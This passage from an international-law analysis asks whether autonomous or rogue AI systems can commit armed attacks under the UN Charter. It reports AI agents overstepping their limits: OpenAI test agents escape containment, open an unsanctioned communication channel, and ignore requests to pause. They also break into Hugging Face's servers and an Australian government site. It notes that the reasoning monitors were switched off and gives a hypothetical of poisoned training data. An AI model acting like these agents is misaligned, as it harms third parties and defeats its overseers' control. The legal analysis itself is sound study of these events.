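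Johnston treats AI as a means of deciding to use force, or of supplying reasons for a decision that people make. The use of AI does not make a strike graver, because gravity depends on scale and effects. She accepts that lawyers will have to consider what an "imminent" attack means when machines make the decisions. She leaves most of the remaining consequences to other rules of international law, especially those on attribution, and does not want the standards in the law of self-defence to change in anticipation.

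Her position is practical because a victim does not need to know what happened inside the attacker's command centre or software. If a missile destroys a city, the damage is the same whether a general gave the order or a targeting program misread a radar signal. But she has to explain away the court's remarks in the Oil Platforms case, and many writers on the use of force disagree with her starting point.

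### Buchan on intention and causation

Russell Buchan addresses these writers directly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026), which concerns Article 2(4), not Article 51. He asks whether a state breaks the prohibition when it deploys an AI system that then uses force the state did not intend. He reports that most commentators think only an intentional use of force breaks it. He distinguishes three versions of that requirement and rejects them all in favour of objective responsibility, under which a state answers for the force it causes, whether or not it was at fault. The table applies each approach to three accidents.

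| What Article 2(4) requires | State A aims at one target in State B and hits another there | State A aims at State B and hits State C | State A's missile launches by malfunction and hits State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific intent to hit that target | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Hostile intent towards that state | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| General intent to use force | Breach | Breach | No breach |
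| Objective responsibility (Buchan's view) | Breach if foreseeable | Breach if foreseeable | Breach if foreseeable |

The few commentators who examine intention closely generally favour requiring hostile intent. One of their arguments is that the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, the forerunner of Article 2(4), outlawed war "as an instrument of national policy", and a state can hardly pursue a policy by accident. Buchan replies that the Charter's drafters deliberately prohibited more than the pact had. The commentators also argue that a threat of force requires intention and that Article 2(4) covers threats and uses of force together. Buchan answers that the two prohibitions can have different conditions even though they share a sentence.

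The main dispute over state practice concerns the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. An American aircraft relying on an outdated map struck the embassy and killed several Chinese nationals. China called this a gross violation of its sovereignty and of the conventions on diplomatic relations, but did not expressly invoke the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Commentators infer that China saw no breach of that ban because the United States had not meant to attack China. But Buchan points out that China demanded that NATO take responsibility "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq spoke of a violation of the Charter.

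This is weak evidence for either side. China's words fit a complaint about the protection of embassies just as well as a complaint about force. Russia opposed the entire bombing campaign, so its reference to the Charter may not have been about the embassy specifically.

Buchan has better evidence in recent government statements on cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand judge an operation by its "intended or reasonably expected" effects, and the African Union also refers to expected effects. None of the statements he examined makes intention a precondition. The United States listed intent as one factor among several in a 2012 speech by Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, quoted in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law* (Schmitt, 2017). However, these statements concern operations that a state chose to launch. They show that a government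 may be held responsible for effects it did not want, but they do not settle what happens when nobody decided to launch an operation.

Buchan uses causation to limit objective responsibility. The state's conduct must be a factual cause of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. It must also be a legal cause, which Buchan tests by asking whether a reasonable state would have foreseen the harm in the ordinary course of events. If a government sends a surveillance drone into forecast storms and it crashes on a village across the border, the government is responsible. It would not be responsible if good weather had been forecast and a freak storm had brought the drone down. The same test applies when an outsider hacks or tricks the system, so a state that deploys software it knows to be vulnerable cannot blame the hacker alone.

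On this approach, the Indian missile launch could in principle have breached Article 2(4) even though nobody ordered a strike, because a reasonable military would foresee that leaving combat connectors attached and ignoring warnings might lead to a launch. But Buchan also thinks that the prohibition covers only sufficiently serious force, and damage to a few buildings would probably not be enough.

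Schmitt notes that every armed attack must at least be a use of force, so the dispute over intention in Article 2(4) also affects self-defence. If force must be intentional, as the commentators whom Buchan criticises argue, then an armed attack by a state must be intentional too, and Johnston is wrong. If Buchan is right, Johnston may be right too, but an armed attack could still require intention as an extra condition.

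### When intention matters without being required

Intention can matter to self-defence without being required for every armed attack. Schmitt writes that either the resulting harm or the harm the attacker intended must be severe enough. A missile fired at a city may therefore be an armed attack even if it falls into the sea and harms nobody, because the attacker intended severe harm. If the missile hits the city, the damage alone can be enough.

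Specialists disagree about whether an armed attack requires intention. At an October 2022 meeting summarised in the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2024), participants discussed whether a programmer's mistake could produce a use of force. Their example was Stuxnet, malicious software that reached a nuclear facility and then spread around the world. Some wanted to consider intent and attempts when assessing an armed attack, while others preferred to consider only scale and effects. They also disagreed about whether a plane crash is a foreseeable result of disabling satellite navigation, which suggests that Buchan's test would be harder to apply than his weather example implies.

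Intention also affects whether force in reply is necessary. If a launch was an accident and no other is likely, the victim has nothing left to stop, so force in reply would be unlawful even if the launch counted as an armed attack. Some participants in the Estonian workshop made this point about cases where nothing suggests further attacks, but others answered that a victim can rarely be sure none will follow. The necessity requirement explains Pakistan's position in 2022 better than a rule that accidents can never be armed attacks. Pakistan had no need to use force once the missile had landed, and especially once India had called it a mistake.

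### Autonomous systems that fire in error

Deeks, who wrote the leading article on the "unwilling or unable" test, has more recently examined what happens when a state's autonomous system wrongly uses force in self-defence. She gives three hypothetical cases involving armed underwater vehicles. In the first, two of State B's warships are passing lawfully through State A's territorial sea when A's vehicles malfunction, misidentify the ships as attackers and sink them.

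In the second case, State B secretly corrupts the data on which State A trains its vehicles. The vehicles misidentify a cruise ship from State C as a warship about to attack, and fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre on C's territory. In the third case, both states' vehicles act as they were trained to. State A's vehicles use sonar to inspect State B's, which jam the sonar. A's vehicles treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and B's vehicles respond by sinking A's.

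Deeks asks how much care a state must take to avoid breaking the law in such cases. If the Charter imposes strict liability, State A is responsible for the sunken warships however well it tested its vehicles. She tentatively prefers a more lenient rule, under which an honest and objectively reasonable mistake is not a breach. But she would set a demanding standard of reasonableness for AI. Before deploying a system, she argues, a state should require very high confidence in its performance, try to hack it, and test it against rival systems. She thinks states should now expect escalation like that in the third case, though it might once have counted as an unforeseeable accident.

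State practice on honest mistakes is divided. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Buchan quotes Iran's argument to the International Court of Justice that a mistake would not have made the act "any less unlawful". Deeks, relying on work by the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, notes that the United States suggested the opposite and that several other governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree. This weakens Buchan's claim that practice favours objective responsibility, though the statements about cyber operations that support him are more recent.

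The victim's right to defend itself cannot, however, depend on the standard of care. Suppose State A's vehicles had sunk one of State B's warships and were still firing at the other. If A's honest mistake meant that no armed attack had occurred, B would have no right under Article 51 to destroy the vehicles, and the more carefully A had tested them, the less protection B would have. It makes more sense to let B defend itself and to decide separately whether A is responsible for the error. Deeks takes a similar approach to State C, which should conclude that a forcible response is unnecessary if it believes A's account of the sabotage. A's innocence then matters because it makes another attack less likely.

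### Consequences for a rogue AI

If an armed attack requires no intention, as Johnston's argument implies, the victim of a rogue AI would not have to prove that the system wanted anything or understood what it was doing. A program that disabled one hospital network after another would be just as dangerous whether or not the law treated it as having a mind.

Even a strict interpretation of the Oil Platforms judgment might allow an attack by software to count as an armed attack. Software that selected only one country's hospitals would be "aimed specifically" at that country in an ordinary sense, just as a homing missile is aimed at a ship. It would be much harder to show a "specific intention" of causing harm, because that phrase normally describes a person's state of mind. If the court meant the phrase as a condition of self-defence, the victim's claim would probably fail. If the court used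 it only to identify the target or to measure the gravity of the attack, the software's pattern of attacks could serve the same purpose.

But Johnston, Buchan and Deeks all write about systems that states deploy. Johnston calls AI a means, which implies a user, and she can leave many questions to the rules of attribution because an army's autonomous weapon already belongs to a state. Buchan expressly leaves aside whether the customary prohibition on force binds non-state actors, and his causation test concerns what a state's own conduct has brought about. Deeks asks whether a state was careful enough. No state is using a rogue AI, so their reasons for ignoring an AI's mental state do not establish who the attacker is in that case.

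Buchan's last example is the closest to this problem. A state sends software to copy data from another state's computers, and the software learns to delete data or shut down networks, an ability its developers never gave it. Buchan thought the technology had not yet reached this stage, but the 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face puts that in doubt. He argues that a state that launches such a system without reasonable confidence in how it will behave should be held responsible for the force that results.

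On that view, a government whose military AI escaped its control could still be responsible for the damage, and the victim might not have to show that the AI itself was an armed attacker. But the system may now be running in a third country, and the launching government's responsibility would not by itself justify bombing servers there. The argument also does not apply to a system that a private company built and lost control of, unless a state's conduct connects that state to the attack.

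A state's intentions can be legally irrelevant partly because attribution has already established that the state is responsible for the force. When a radar operator or a targeting program makes a mistake, the victim can still complain to a government, demand compensation and ask it to stop. If a rogue AI causes the harm, there may be no one to whom the victim can make these demands. The victim would also need a separate argument that the harm was an armed attack even though no state, group or person carried it out.

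## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and whether an AI system can be a non-state actor

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing for their ability to attack software broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No state was using the systems, and no human had picked Hugging Face as a target. The intrusion fell far short of an armed attack, but both companies have described it in some detail, and their accounts give a fair idea of how closely AI systems already resemble the armed groups that states have treated as attackers.

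### What happened in July 2026

The systems were agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps by running programs and acting on the results. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the activity. Each agent's task was to break into a piece of software and retrieve an answer. OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but had tried to keep them off the internet. By 8 July, some agents that were stuck on their tasks had got onto the internet and were exchanging messages through a channel that OpenAI had not provided. They then looked for the answers on other companies' computers.

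OpenAI (2026) said in July that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Agents were running programs on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and a day later they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, removed the agents and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down its test runs, and the next day it linked its own agents to the intrusion. It informed Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model.

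The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the credentials. OpenAI later added that some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset, and that agents had used accounts on four other services without permission. Neither company reported any injury or physical damage. Hugging Face went to the police, and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that it did so before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

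### Why the intrusion was not an armed attack

The intrusion's effects alone rule it out as an armed attack. An article on the International Law Blog (2026) counts Australia, Estonia, France and the United States among the states that judge a possible cyber use of force mainly by its consequences, and stolen data and rebuilt servers do not resemble the consequences of a military attack. The intrusion also fell below the much lower threshold in California and New York laws, which require large AI companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Booth notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the intrusion.

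OpenAI's part in the events is a weaker reason. It matters a great deal on the state-only reading, because a private company started the test and no state directed it. But if a similar intrusion had shut down hospitals and killed hundreds of people, a lawyer who accepts self-defence against non-state actors could not dismiss the victim's claim merely because a company was involved. The company's role would matter for deciding who the attacker was and whether someone could end the attack without force.

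The intrusion may not have crossed a border. Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, and Hugging Face did not disclose where its servers were. OpenAI mentions credentials taken from machines in "four regions". Cloud companies use "region" to mean a cluster of data centres, so the four could be in one country or several. If the agents and the servers were all in the United States, the intrusion was a matter for the American police and raised no question of force between countries.

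An earlier incident did reach a foreign government's system. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government website for health statistics. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the agent reached data that was not yet public, and that this may be the first time an AI agent hacked a government system on its own. The Australian government learned of the breach almost three months later. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company apologised on 29 September.

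Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "obviously unacceptable". ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent had "infiltrated" the site. This is how a government would complain about a break-in. He had no reason to use stronger language, since the agent had not opened anyone's medical records and the wider network was unharmed.

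Violation of sovereignty is a closer legal category for such a breach. Tsvetelina van Benthem takes this approach in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state*, published on EJIL: Talk! on 2 October 2026. She lists the Hugging Face and Australian cases alongside a German website that OpenAI agents had taken over in the spring, and four incidents involving models from the AI company Anthropic. In her view, the incidents had so far arisen between companies, or between companies and governments, but might soon affect relations between states. This suggests that no government had yet accused another of using force against Hugging Face.

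Even the strictest view of sovereignty does not easily cover these cases. According to an article in Lawfare, France and the African Union regard any unauthorised access to a country's computer systems as a violation, whatever its effects. But the African Union's text refers to access "by a State". A company whose agent accesses a government website without authorisation is not a state, so the victim would first have to attribute the company's conduct to one.

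### Directed, unsupervised and unstoppable systems

AI systems called "autonomous" can be under different degrees of human control. For example, a gang that chooses the target directs the system it uses, even if the system plans every step itself.

OpenAI's agents were not directed in that sense. People had told them to solve a hacking test, not to attack another company, and OpenAI regarded what they did as contrary to their task. They were also unsupervised. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Still, the agents were not a rogue AI, because OpenAI could have stopped them at any time between 8 and 19 July if it had known that it needed to.

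A system that nobody can stop would have to keep running on computers that its developer does not control. The agents partly met this condition. They used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data, and Hugging Face found that the system coordinating the attack moved itself between public online services. But as far as OpenAI has reported, no copy of the model itself was running beyond the company's reach. If the model's weights, the files of numbers that make it work, had been copied to rented servers abroad, switching off the test would not have been enough to stop it.

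A victim may be unable to tell from outside whether an AI system is merely unsupervised or cannot be stopped. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were running in a company's own test, and that company could shut them down. But on 16 July Hugging Face suspected that somebody had either bypassed the restrictions on a commercial model or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A government in the same position might conclude within days that nobody could stop the system, and order a strike, even though a few telephone calls to AI developers would have ended the attack. Necessity therefore requires a serious search for someone who can switch the system off, unless the attack is doing so much harm that there is no time to search.

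### The Tadić criteria and what the agents could do

International law already distinguishes an armed group from a crowd of violent individuals, using a test from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Security Council set up in 1993. In the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against prisoners and civilians, the appeals chamber ruled in 1995 that an armed conflict exists where there is "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. In 1997 the trial chamber used the intensity of the fighting and the organisation of the parties to distinguish an armed conflict from banditry or a short-lived revolt.

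In later judgments, notably the 2008 judgment on Kosovo Liberation Army commander Ramush Haradinaj, the tribunal listed indicators that a group is organised. No single indicator is essential. The table compares what OpenAI reported about its agents with the main indicators and with the requirement of sustained violence.

| Indicator | A typical organised armed group | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
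|---|---|---|
| Command | Leaders give orders that members obey | One agent told others to hold and some waited, but no agent had lasting authority |
| Discipline | Rules, with punishment for breaking them | Some agents refused to join in and others ignored requests to pause, with no means of enforcement |
| Planning | Joint operations and a common strategy | Agents divided up the search for flaws and credentials, and shared what they found |
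| Supplies | Weapons, money and recruits | Computing power that OpenAI provided, and other agents that found the messages |
| Base | A headquarters, sometimes territory | OpenAI's computers and footholds on other companies' services |
| A common voice | Spokesmen who can agree to a ceasefire | No agent able to commit the others |
| Sustained violence | Fighting over weeks or months | Several days of intrusion without any violence |

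The agents most resembled an armed group in their planning. OpenAI reports that they called themselves a "swarm" or "collective", and that some stopped working on their own tasks to gain access and information for the rest. OpenAI's security team shut down their message channel in early July, without understanding what it was, but agents had set up another by 8 July.

Command among the agents was much weaker. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised programs on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Any agent could post such an order, and the one that obeyed had no good reason to think the sender was entitled to give it. In an armed group, a commander normally keeps authority even when members dispute a particular order, whereas the agents' coordination depended on whoever happened to be reading the messages.

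Human fighters have separate interests and may run away, so a group of them needs leaders and rules to act as one. But thousands of copies of the same model might act together without any command hierarchy. The July agents give this idea only limited support, because most of the important ones ran on the same model and still got in each other's way. A single system that planned centrally and used copies only to carry out its plans would fit the criteria better.

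The law also requires command because it is a commander's job to make fighters respect limits. Under the Second Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on civil wars, an armed group must be "under responsible command" and able to apply the treaty's rules, such as those on treating the wounded and prisoners humanely. Some OpenAI agents rejected the intrusion as unethical, and some even took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, so software can evidently behave as though it recognised limits. But none of the agents could make the others respect those limits.

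The Tadić criteria determine when the law of armed conflict applies to a group, not when a state may first use force in self-defence under Article 51. Al-Qaeda's attacks of 2001 lasted a single morning, yet many governments treated them as armed attacks without asking whether there had been protracted violence. An AI system that failed the Tadić test might therefore still do something that counted as an armed attack. The criteria are more useful for describing what international lawyers have in mind when they call a group an actor, which is people who can plan together, take orders and keep going.

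### Legal personality

A legal person in international law can hold rights and duties and, to some extent, bring claims. States have full legal personality. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations is also a legal person, but with different rights and duties from a state's, because the subjects of a legal system need not all have the same rights. An AI system has no legal personality, so one might argue that it cannot break the peace between states.

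The treatment of armed groups is a good answer to that argument. Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, binds each party to a civil war, including rebels, but also provides that applying it does not affect the parties' legal status. Governments insisted on this provision because they did not want imposing duties on rebels to amount to recognising them. In 2001 the United States likewise treated al-Qaeda as having carried out armed attacks without suggesting that it was a legal person with rights like a state's. Lack of full legal personality did not prevent states from treating a group as an attacker, so it does not settle whether an AI system can be one.

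A rogue AI differs from an armed group in having no human members. An armed group may have no international personality of its own, but its members have legal duties and a court can try them. When lawyers call a group an attacker, they are partly using shorthand for what those people did together. Armed groups therefore show that an attacker does not need full legal personality, but they do not show that there can be an attacker without any human beings.

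The term "non-state actor" does not close this gap. Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004, on weapons of mass destruction, defines it as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Software might just fit the word "entity". But the definition applies only to that resolution, which requires states to keep such weapons away from non-state actors and to punish those who break the rules. The Council almost certainly had people and organisations in mind. Article 51 does not use the term, so calling an AI system a non-state actor would not by itself give its victim a right to use force.

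This disagreement comes from two different ideas of what an actor is. The first is based on capability, meaning whether the system selects targets, adapts when defenders respond and continues without human help. OpenAI's agents did much of this in July. The second is based on responsibility, so an actor must be able to have duties and answer for breaking them. No AI system meets the second test today, because no court can try one and no treaty imposes obligations on one. A lawyer who wants to treat a rogue AI as an attacker must explain why capability is enough, and cannot find that explanation in state practice.

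### Whether a human attacker can always be found

A sceptic can reply that people build and start every AI system, so the attacker is always human. The Hugging Face case partly supports this argument. People at OpenAI designed the test and lowered the safeguards. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the staff who responded to the July disruption did not recognise the significance of this. By 21 July, the attacker that had seemed unknown had turned out to be OpenAI, a well-known company with a security team and lawyers.

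Much of the legal writing that followed is also about which humans are responsible. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, an assumption that AI agents now test. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds important gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but said his company would not sue for now. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. An article in Just Security focuses more on governments and warns that a state losing control of agents in its own cyber operations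 could lead to escalation.

These priorities are sensible, because courts and regulators can do more about a careless company than about its software. But someone can be responsible for a danger without being the attacker. If a laboratory negligently lets a dangerous virus escape into a neighbouring country, it may owe heavy compensation and its managers may go to prison, but few people would say it had attacked that country. OpenAI's carelessness is more like the laboratory's negligence than al-Qaeda's planning.

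Treating the developer as the attacker could also expose it to military force. Suppose the agent in Australia had shut down hospitals and killed hundreds of people. If OpenAI's negligence made the company an armed attacker, then on the wider reading of Article 51 Australia might claim a right to use force against it in the United States. It would be far better for Australia to demand that OpenAI switch the agent off, and to seek compensation afterwards. Force against the company also would not stop any copies already running on servers elsewhere.

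The word "always" is doubtful too. Investigators found OpenAI quickly because its own security team was looking into the same activity. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model, modifies it and loses control of it may leave no such trail, and OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon. The victim might easily identify the original model's developer, but if that developer had no power over the modified copy, nobody could call off the attack.

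## The argument that an armed attack is defined by the event, not by its author

If an armed attack is defined by the event and not by its author, a rogue AI's attack could qualify even if the victim cannot name a human attacker. Tsagourias argues for this reading at length, but he was writing about groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah and does not discuss AI. Applying his argument to a rogue AI would require showing that it is right about armed groups, which many scholars deny, and that it still holds when no human is behind the attack.

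### The wording and purpose of Article 51

Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond* (Kreß, 2026) points out that these words describe the means of the attack ("armed") and its victim, but not its author. None of the Charter's authentic language versions requires the attacker to be a state. Before 1945, governments had also used "attack" for cross-border violence by private persons, so the word had no settled meaning that excluded them.

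Tsagourias concludes from this wording that an armed attack is a factual occurrence. He argues that when the International Court of Justice measures an attack by its scale and effects, it is describing facts, not identifying a breach of Article 2(4). He quotes a 2018 report in which the International Law Association calls self-defence "a right triggered by an act, rather than the actor".

Governments have been less clear. India said at the Arria-formula meeting of 2021 that the source of an attack "is irrelevant to the existence of the right of self-defense". But India was referring to states and non-state actors, and it listed conditions that would make the right much narrower in practice. Tsagourias cites the African Union's defence pact of 2005, which includes armed force by non-state actors in its definition of aggression. Kreß, however, reports that an African Union document of January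 2024 says self-defence requires an armed attack by a state. In 2016 the 120 states of the Non-Aligned Movement declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". Kreß considers this declaration too general to prove much.

The best-known judicial support comes from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2019). In December 2015 the German parliament approved sending up to 1,200 soldiers to support the campaign against Islamic State. They flew reconnaissance and refuelling aircraft and protected a French aircraft carrier, among other tasks. The parliamentary group of the Left Party objected that the government was interpreting the UN Charter more broadly than parliament had approved when West Germany joined the UN in 1973.

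The court answered that the wording of Article 51 does not rule out non-state attackers and that the article's purpose supports including them. States have given up the use of force, and in return they must remain able to defend themselves against attacks, "regardless of the aggressor". Most threats had come from other states in the past, but the court said this "merely describes historic realities" and does not have to limit the right. A lawyer could likewise argue that the right does not have to be limited to attacks by humans just because every attacker so far has been human.

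The order of 17 September 2019 is weaker authority than these quotations suggest. The court dismissed the application as inadmissible because the Left Party had not shown that the government could have violated parliament's own rights. The court also considered its own view of the government's interpretation irrelevant. Just Security's *The German Constitutional Court on the Right of Self-Defense Against ISIS* found the result unsurprising given the state of the debate. In March 2019 a higher administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia had gone further and assumed that the right of self-defense was "no longer limited to armed attacks by states", in a passage that Tsagourias quotes. But that court relied on broad state practice, and no such practice exists for AI.

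### Whether self-defence is an exception to Article 2(4)

Opponents of the author-neutral reading reply that Article 51 is an exception to Article 2(4) and must be read with it. In their view, an "armed attack" must be a grave case of what Article 2(4) forbids, and the exception should be narrow so that it does not undermine the rule. Tsagourias names the Belgian lawyer Olivier Corten, and Brunnée and Toope, among those who interpret self-defence restrictively in light of Article 2(4). *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* reports that Dire Tladi bases his inter-state reading on the framework of the Charter as well as on recent practice. The opponents' concern is serious, because every extension of self-defence reduces some state's protection against being bombed.

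Tsagourias regards self-defence as an independent rule, equal in rank to Article 2(4), rather than an exception to it. In his view, self-defence has its own conditions, so the fact that Article 2(4) binds only states does not affect who can commit an armed attack. Self-defence is much older than the ban on force, which began to take legal form only in the late 1920s. The Charter preserves it as an "inherent" right and places it in Chapter VII, with the powers of the Security Council, while Article 2(4) is in Chapter I. Tsagourias also notes that the International Court of Justice usually checks whether the conditions of self-defence are present and turns to the ban on force only if they are not. If self-defence were an exception, he argues, the court would consider the ban first.

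These arguments prove little. A court may take two questions in whichever order is convenient, and Tsagourias's footnote lists paragraph 193 of the Nicaragua judgment as authority against him. The drafting history that Kreß sets out gives a simpler explanation for Article 51's placement in the Charter. Latin American governments feared that the Security Council's control over collective action would prevent them from defending each other under the Act of Chapultepec, a regional agreement of 1945. The negotiators in San Francisco added Article 51 late in the negotiations to reassure them.

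The dispute over whether Articles 2(4) and 51 form a single rule matters less than either side suggests, because Kreß treats them as one and still finds room for attacks by armed groups. Article 2(4) concerns the conduct of states because it is a prohibition addressed to them. Under Article 51, an armed attack is the condition for a state's right to self-defence, and a state can have that right whether the attacker is another state or a group. The ban on force would still have meaning if states could respond to attacks by groups. Some opponents add that self-defence must give way to the Security Council, whose powers concern peace between states. Kreß answers that a group's attack across a border can threaten that peace, and the Council has repeatedly treated such attacks as threats.

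The drafting history gives the opponents a better argument. On 12 May 1945 the United States proposed to allow individual self-defence against "aggression by any state" and collective self-defence against an "armed attack". The collective provision referred to the Act of Chapultepec, which concerned attacks by states. Britain thought "aggression" too hard to define, so a joint draft of the same day used "armed attack" for both kinds. Kreß finds no sign that anyone meant this change to cover attackers other than states.

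Kreß believes that individual self-defence against armed groups survived on another basis. While drafting Article 2(4), the negotiators agreed that the use of arms in legitimate self-defence remained "admitted and unimpaired". That could include the right Britain claimed in the Caroline affair to act across a border against private persons whom the neighbouring government could not restrain. The legal scholar Tadashi Mori calls this the "policing" concept of self-defence. Kreß concludes that a state attacked by an armed group may defend itself, but that its allies may not invoke collective self-defence to join in. He still places the whole matter in a grey area.

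This history would be little help to the victim of a rogue AI, because the old policing right was about people, such as the men on Navy Island. If Kreß is also right about collective self-defence, a small country without long-range aircraft or a capable cyber force could not ask an ally to strike the servers. Most governments would probably find that result strange, since Article 51 mentions individual and collective self-defence together and makes both depend on the same armed attack.

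### Ago's theory that self-defence responds to a wrong

Roberto Ago, an Italian lawyer who led the International Law Commission's work on state responsibility, saw self-defence as a kind of sanction. Using force is normally unlawful, and the Commission's 1980 report explains that the victim's response is not unlawful only because "the action which provoked it was wrongful". The United Nations record of that session includes self-defence, as draft article 34, among the circumstances that excuse an otherwise wrongful act.

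Ago's theory rules out self-defence against an armed group acting alone. The group cannot breach Article 2(4), so the victim state can at most plead necessity towards the state where the group is located. The theory would rule out self-defence against a rogue AI even more clearly, since software has no legal duties at all.

Tsagourias objects to treating self-defence as a sanction, because sanctions enforce the law or punish those who break it, while self-defence only repels an attack. Under a sanction theory, the victim could respond to any wrong, even if force was not needed to stop it, and could make the response harsh enough to punish. He adds that if self-defence were a sanction for breaching Article 2(4), which bans the use of force, every breach should trigger it, but only the gravest do. A state facing an imminent attack also could not defend itself, because nobody would have broken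 the ban yet.

Tsagourias's argument about purpose is the most convincing of these. The victim must stop once it has repelled the attack and removed the danger, however guilty the attacker is, so self-defence does not work as a punishment. The argument about gravity is weaker, since a legal system can sensibly reserve its most dangerous remedy for the worst breaches. The argument about imminent attacks will persuade only those who accept self-defence against them, and Ago took a restrictive view of the right of self-defence.

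However, a lawyer can reject the idea that self-defence is punishment and still think wrongfulness matters. Suppose one state invades another, and the victim lawfully bombs the invader's airfields. The bombing may be as destructive as the invasion, but the invader gains no right of self-defence against it. Kreß accepts this limit when he writes that a state cannot exercise the right against "an internationally lawful armed attack". So the author-neutral reading must exclude force that international law permits, whatever its scale and effects.

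A rogue AI's attack would satisfy that condition, because no rule of international law permits software to shut down a country's hospitals. An attack can lack legal permission even if the attacker has no obligations to breach. But Ago also required that the attacker itself had breached an obligation.

Kreß also offers a way to accept Ago's premise that self-defence presupposes a wrong without accepting his conclusion. The wrong may be that of the state from whose territory the attack comes. This is clearest when the government could have stopped the attack, but Kreß thinks the law of self-defence could also treat the mere failure of a government that was unable to stop it as a wrong "in a purely objective sense". That state would not owe compensation for a breach of duty, but it would have to tolerate the victim's response. On this view it hardly matters whether the attacker is capable of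 wrongdoing, so the argument is easier to extend to software than it first appears. But the victim would still have to show that what came from that state's territory was an armed attack.

Kreß argues that necessity, the alternative to self-defence, cannot excuse force that Article 2(4) forbids and is not available when the response would seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. A government that could rely only on necessity would therefore have no lawful way to stop the attack at its source without the other state's consent or Security Council authorization. Kreß considers that an unfair way to divide the burden between the two states. Tladi would answer that an "innocent" state should not have to bear any of it. Kreß replies that a state is not a mere bystander when the attack comes from territory under its sovereignty, though he does not claim that his own interpretation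 is compelling.

### The case for including a rogue AI

John Draper, writing with Elias Carayannis about a proposed global peace treaty, distinguished a war that a state fights using an artificial superintelligence from one that a superintelligence directs on its own behalf. The legal question could arise much earlier, because a rogue AI need not be superintelligent or have any ambition to rule to disable a country's hospitals.

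If the author-neutral reading is correct, the text of Article 51 does not prevent an AI system from counting as an armed attacker, because it does not contain the words "by a state" or "by a person". A lawyer who refuses to read "by a state" into the article, as Higgins did in the Wall case, needs a reason to read in "by a person".

The purpose of the right of self-defence supports the same conclusion. People in a hospital without power are in equal danger whether a foreign army, a gang or a rogue AI cut off the electricity. If the right exists so that a state that has given up the use of force can still protect itself, it would be odd for that protection to disappear because the source of the harm has no human members. The German court's phrase "regardless of the aggressor" is broad enough to cover an AI system, although the judges were thinking about Islamic State.

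Finally, if self-defence is not a sanction, nobody has to show that the software was guilty, so it does not matter that a rogue AI cannot stand trial or break a treaty. This also fits Johnston's argument that an armed attack requires no intention.

### The case against

State practice weighs against this argument, because the accepted cases all concerned human attackers. Tsagourias tries to rely less on practice by deriving the right of self-defence from the structure of the law, but even he cites India, the African Union and the German courts to show that others agree. A state that bombed servers in another country because of a rogue AI would have no comparable support and would be asking other governments to accept its reasoning after the event.

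His argument also depends on the attacker more than its main claim suggests. He writes that defensive force must be directed against the author of the armed attack, so something must count as an author. For a rogue AI, that could only be the running copies and the machines they use, and those machines probably belong to a hosting company that has done nothing wrong. This difficulty is more practical than logical, because a state can direct force at the source of an attack without treating that source as a person.

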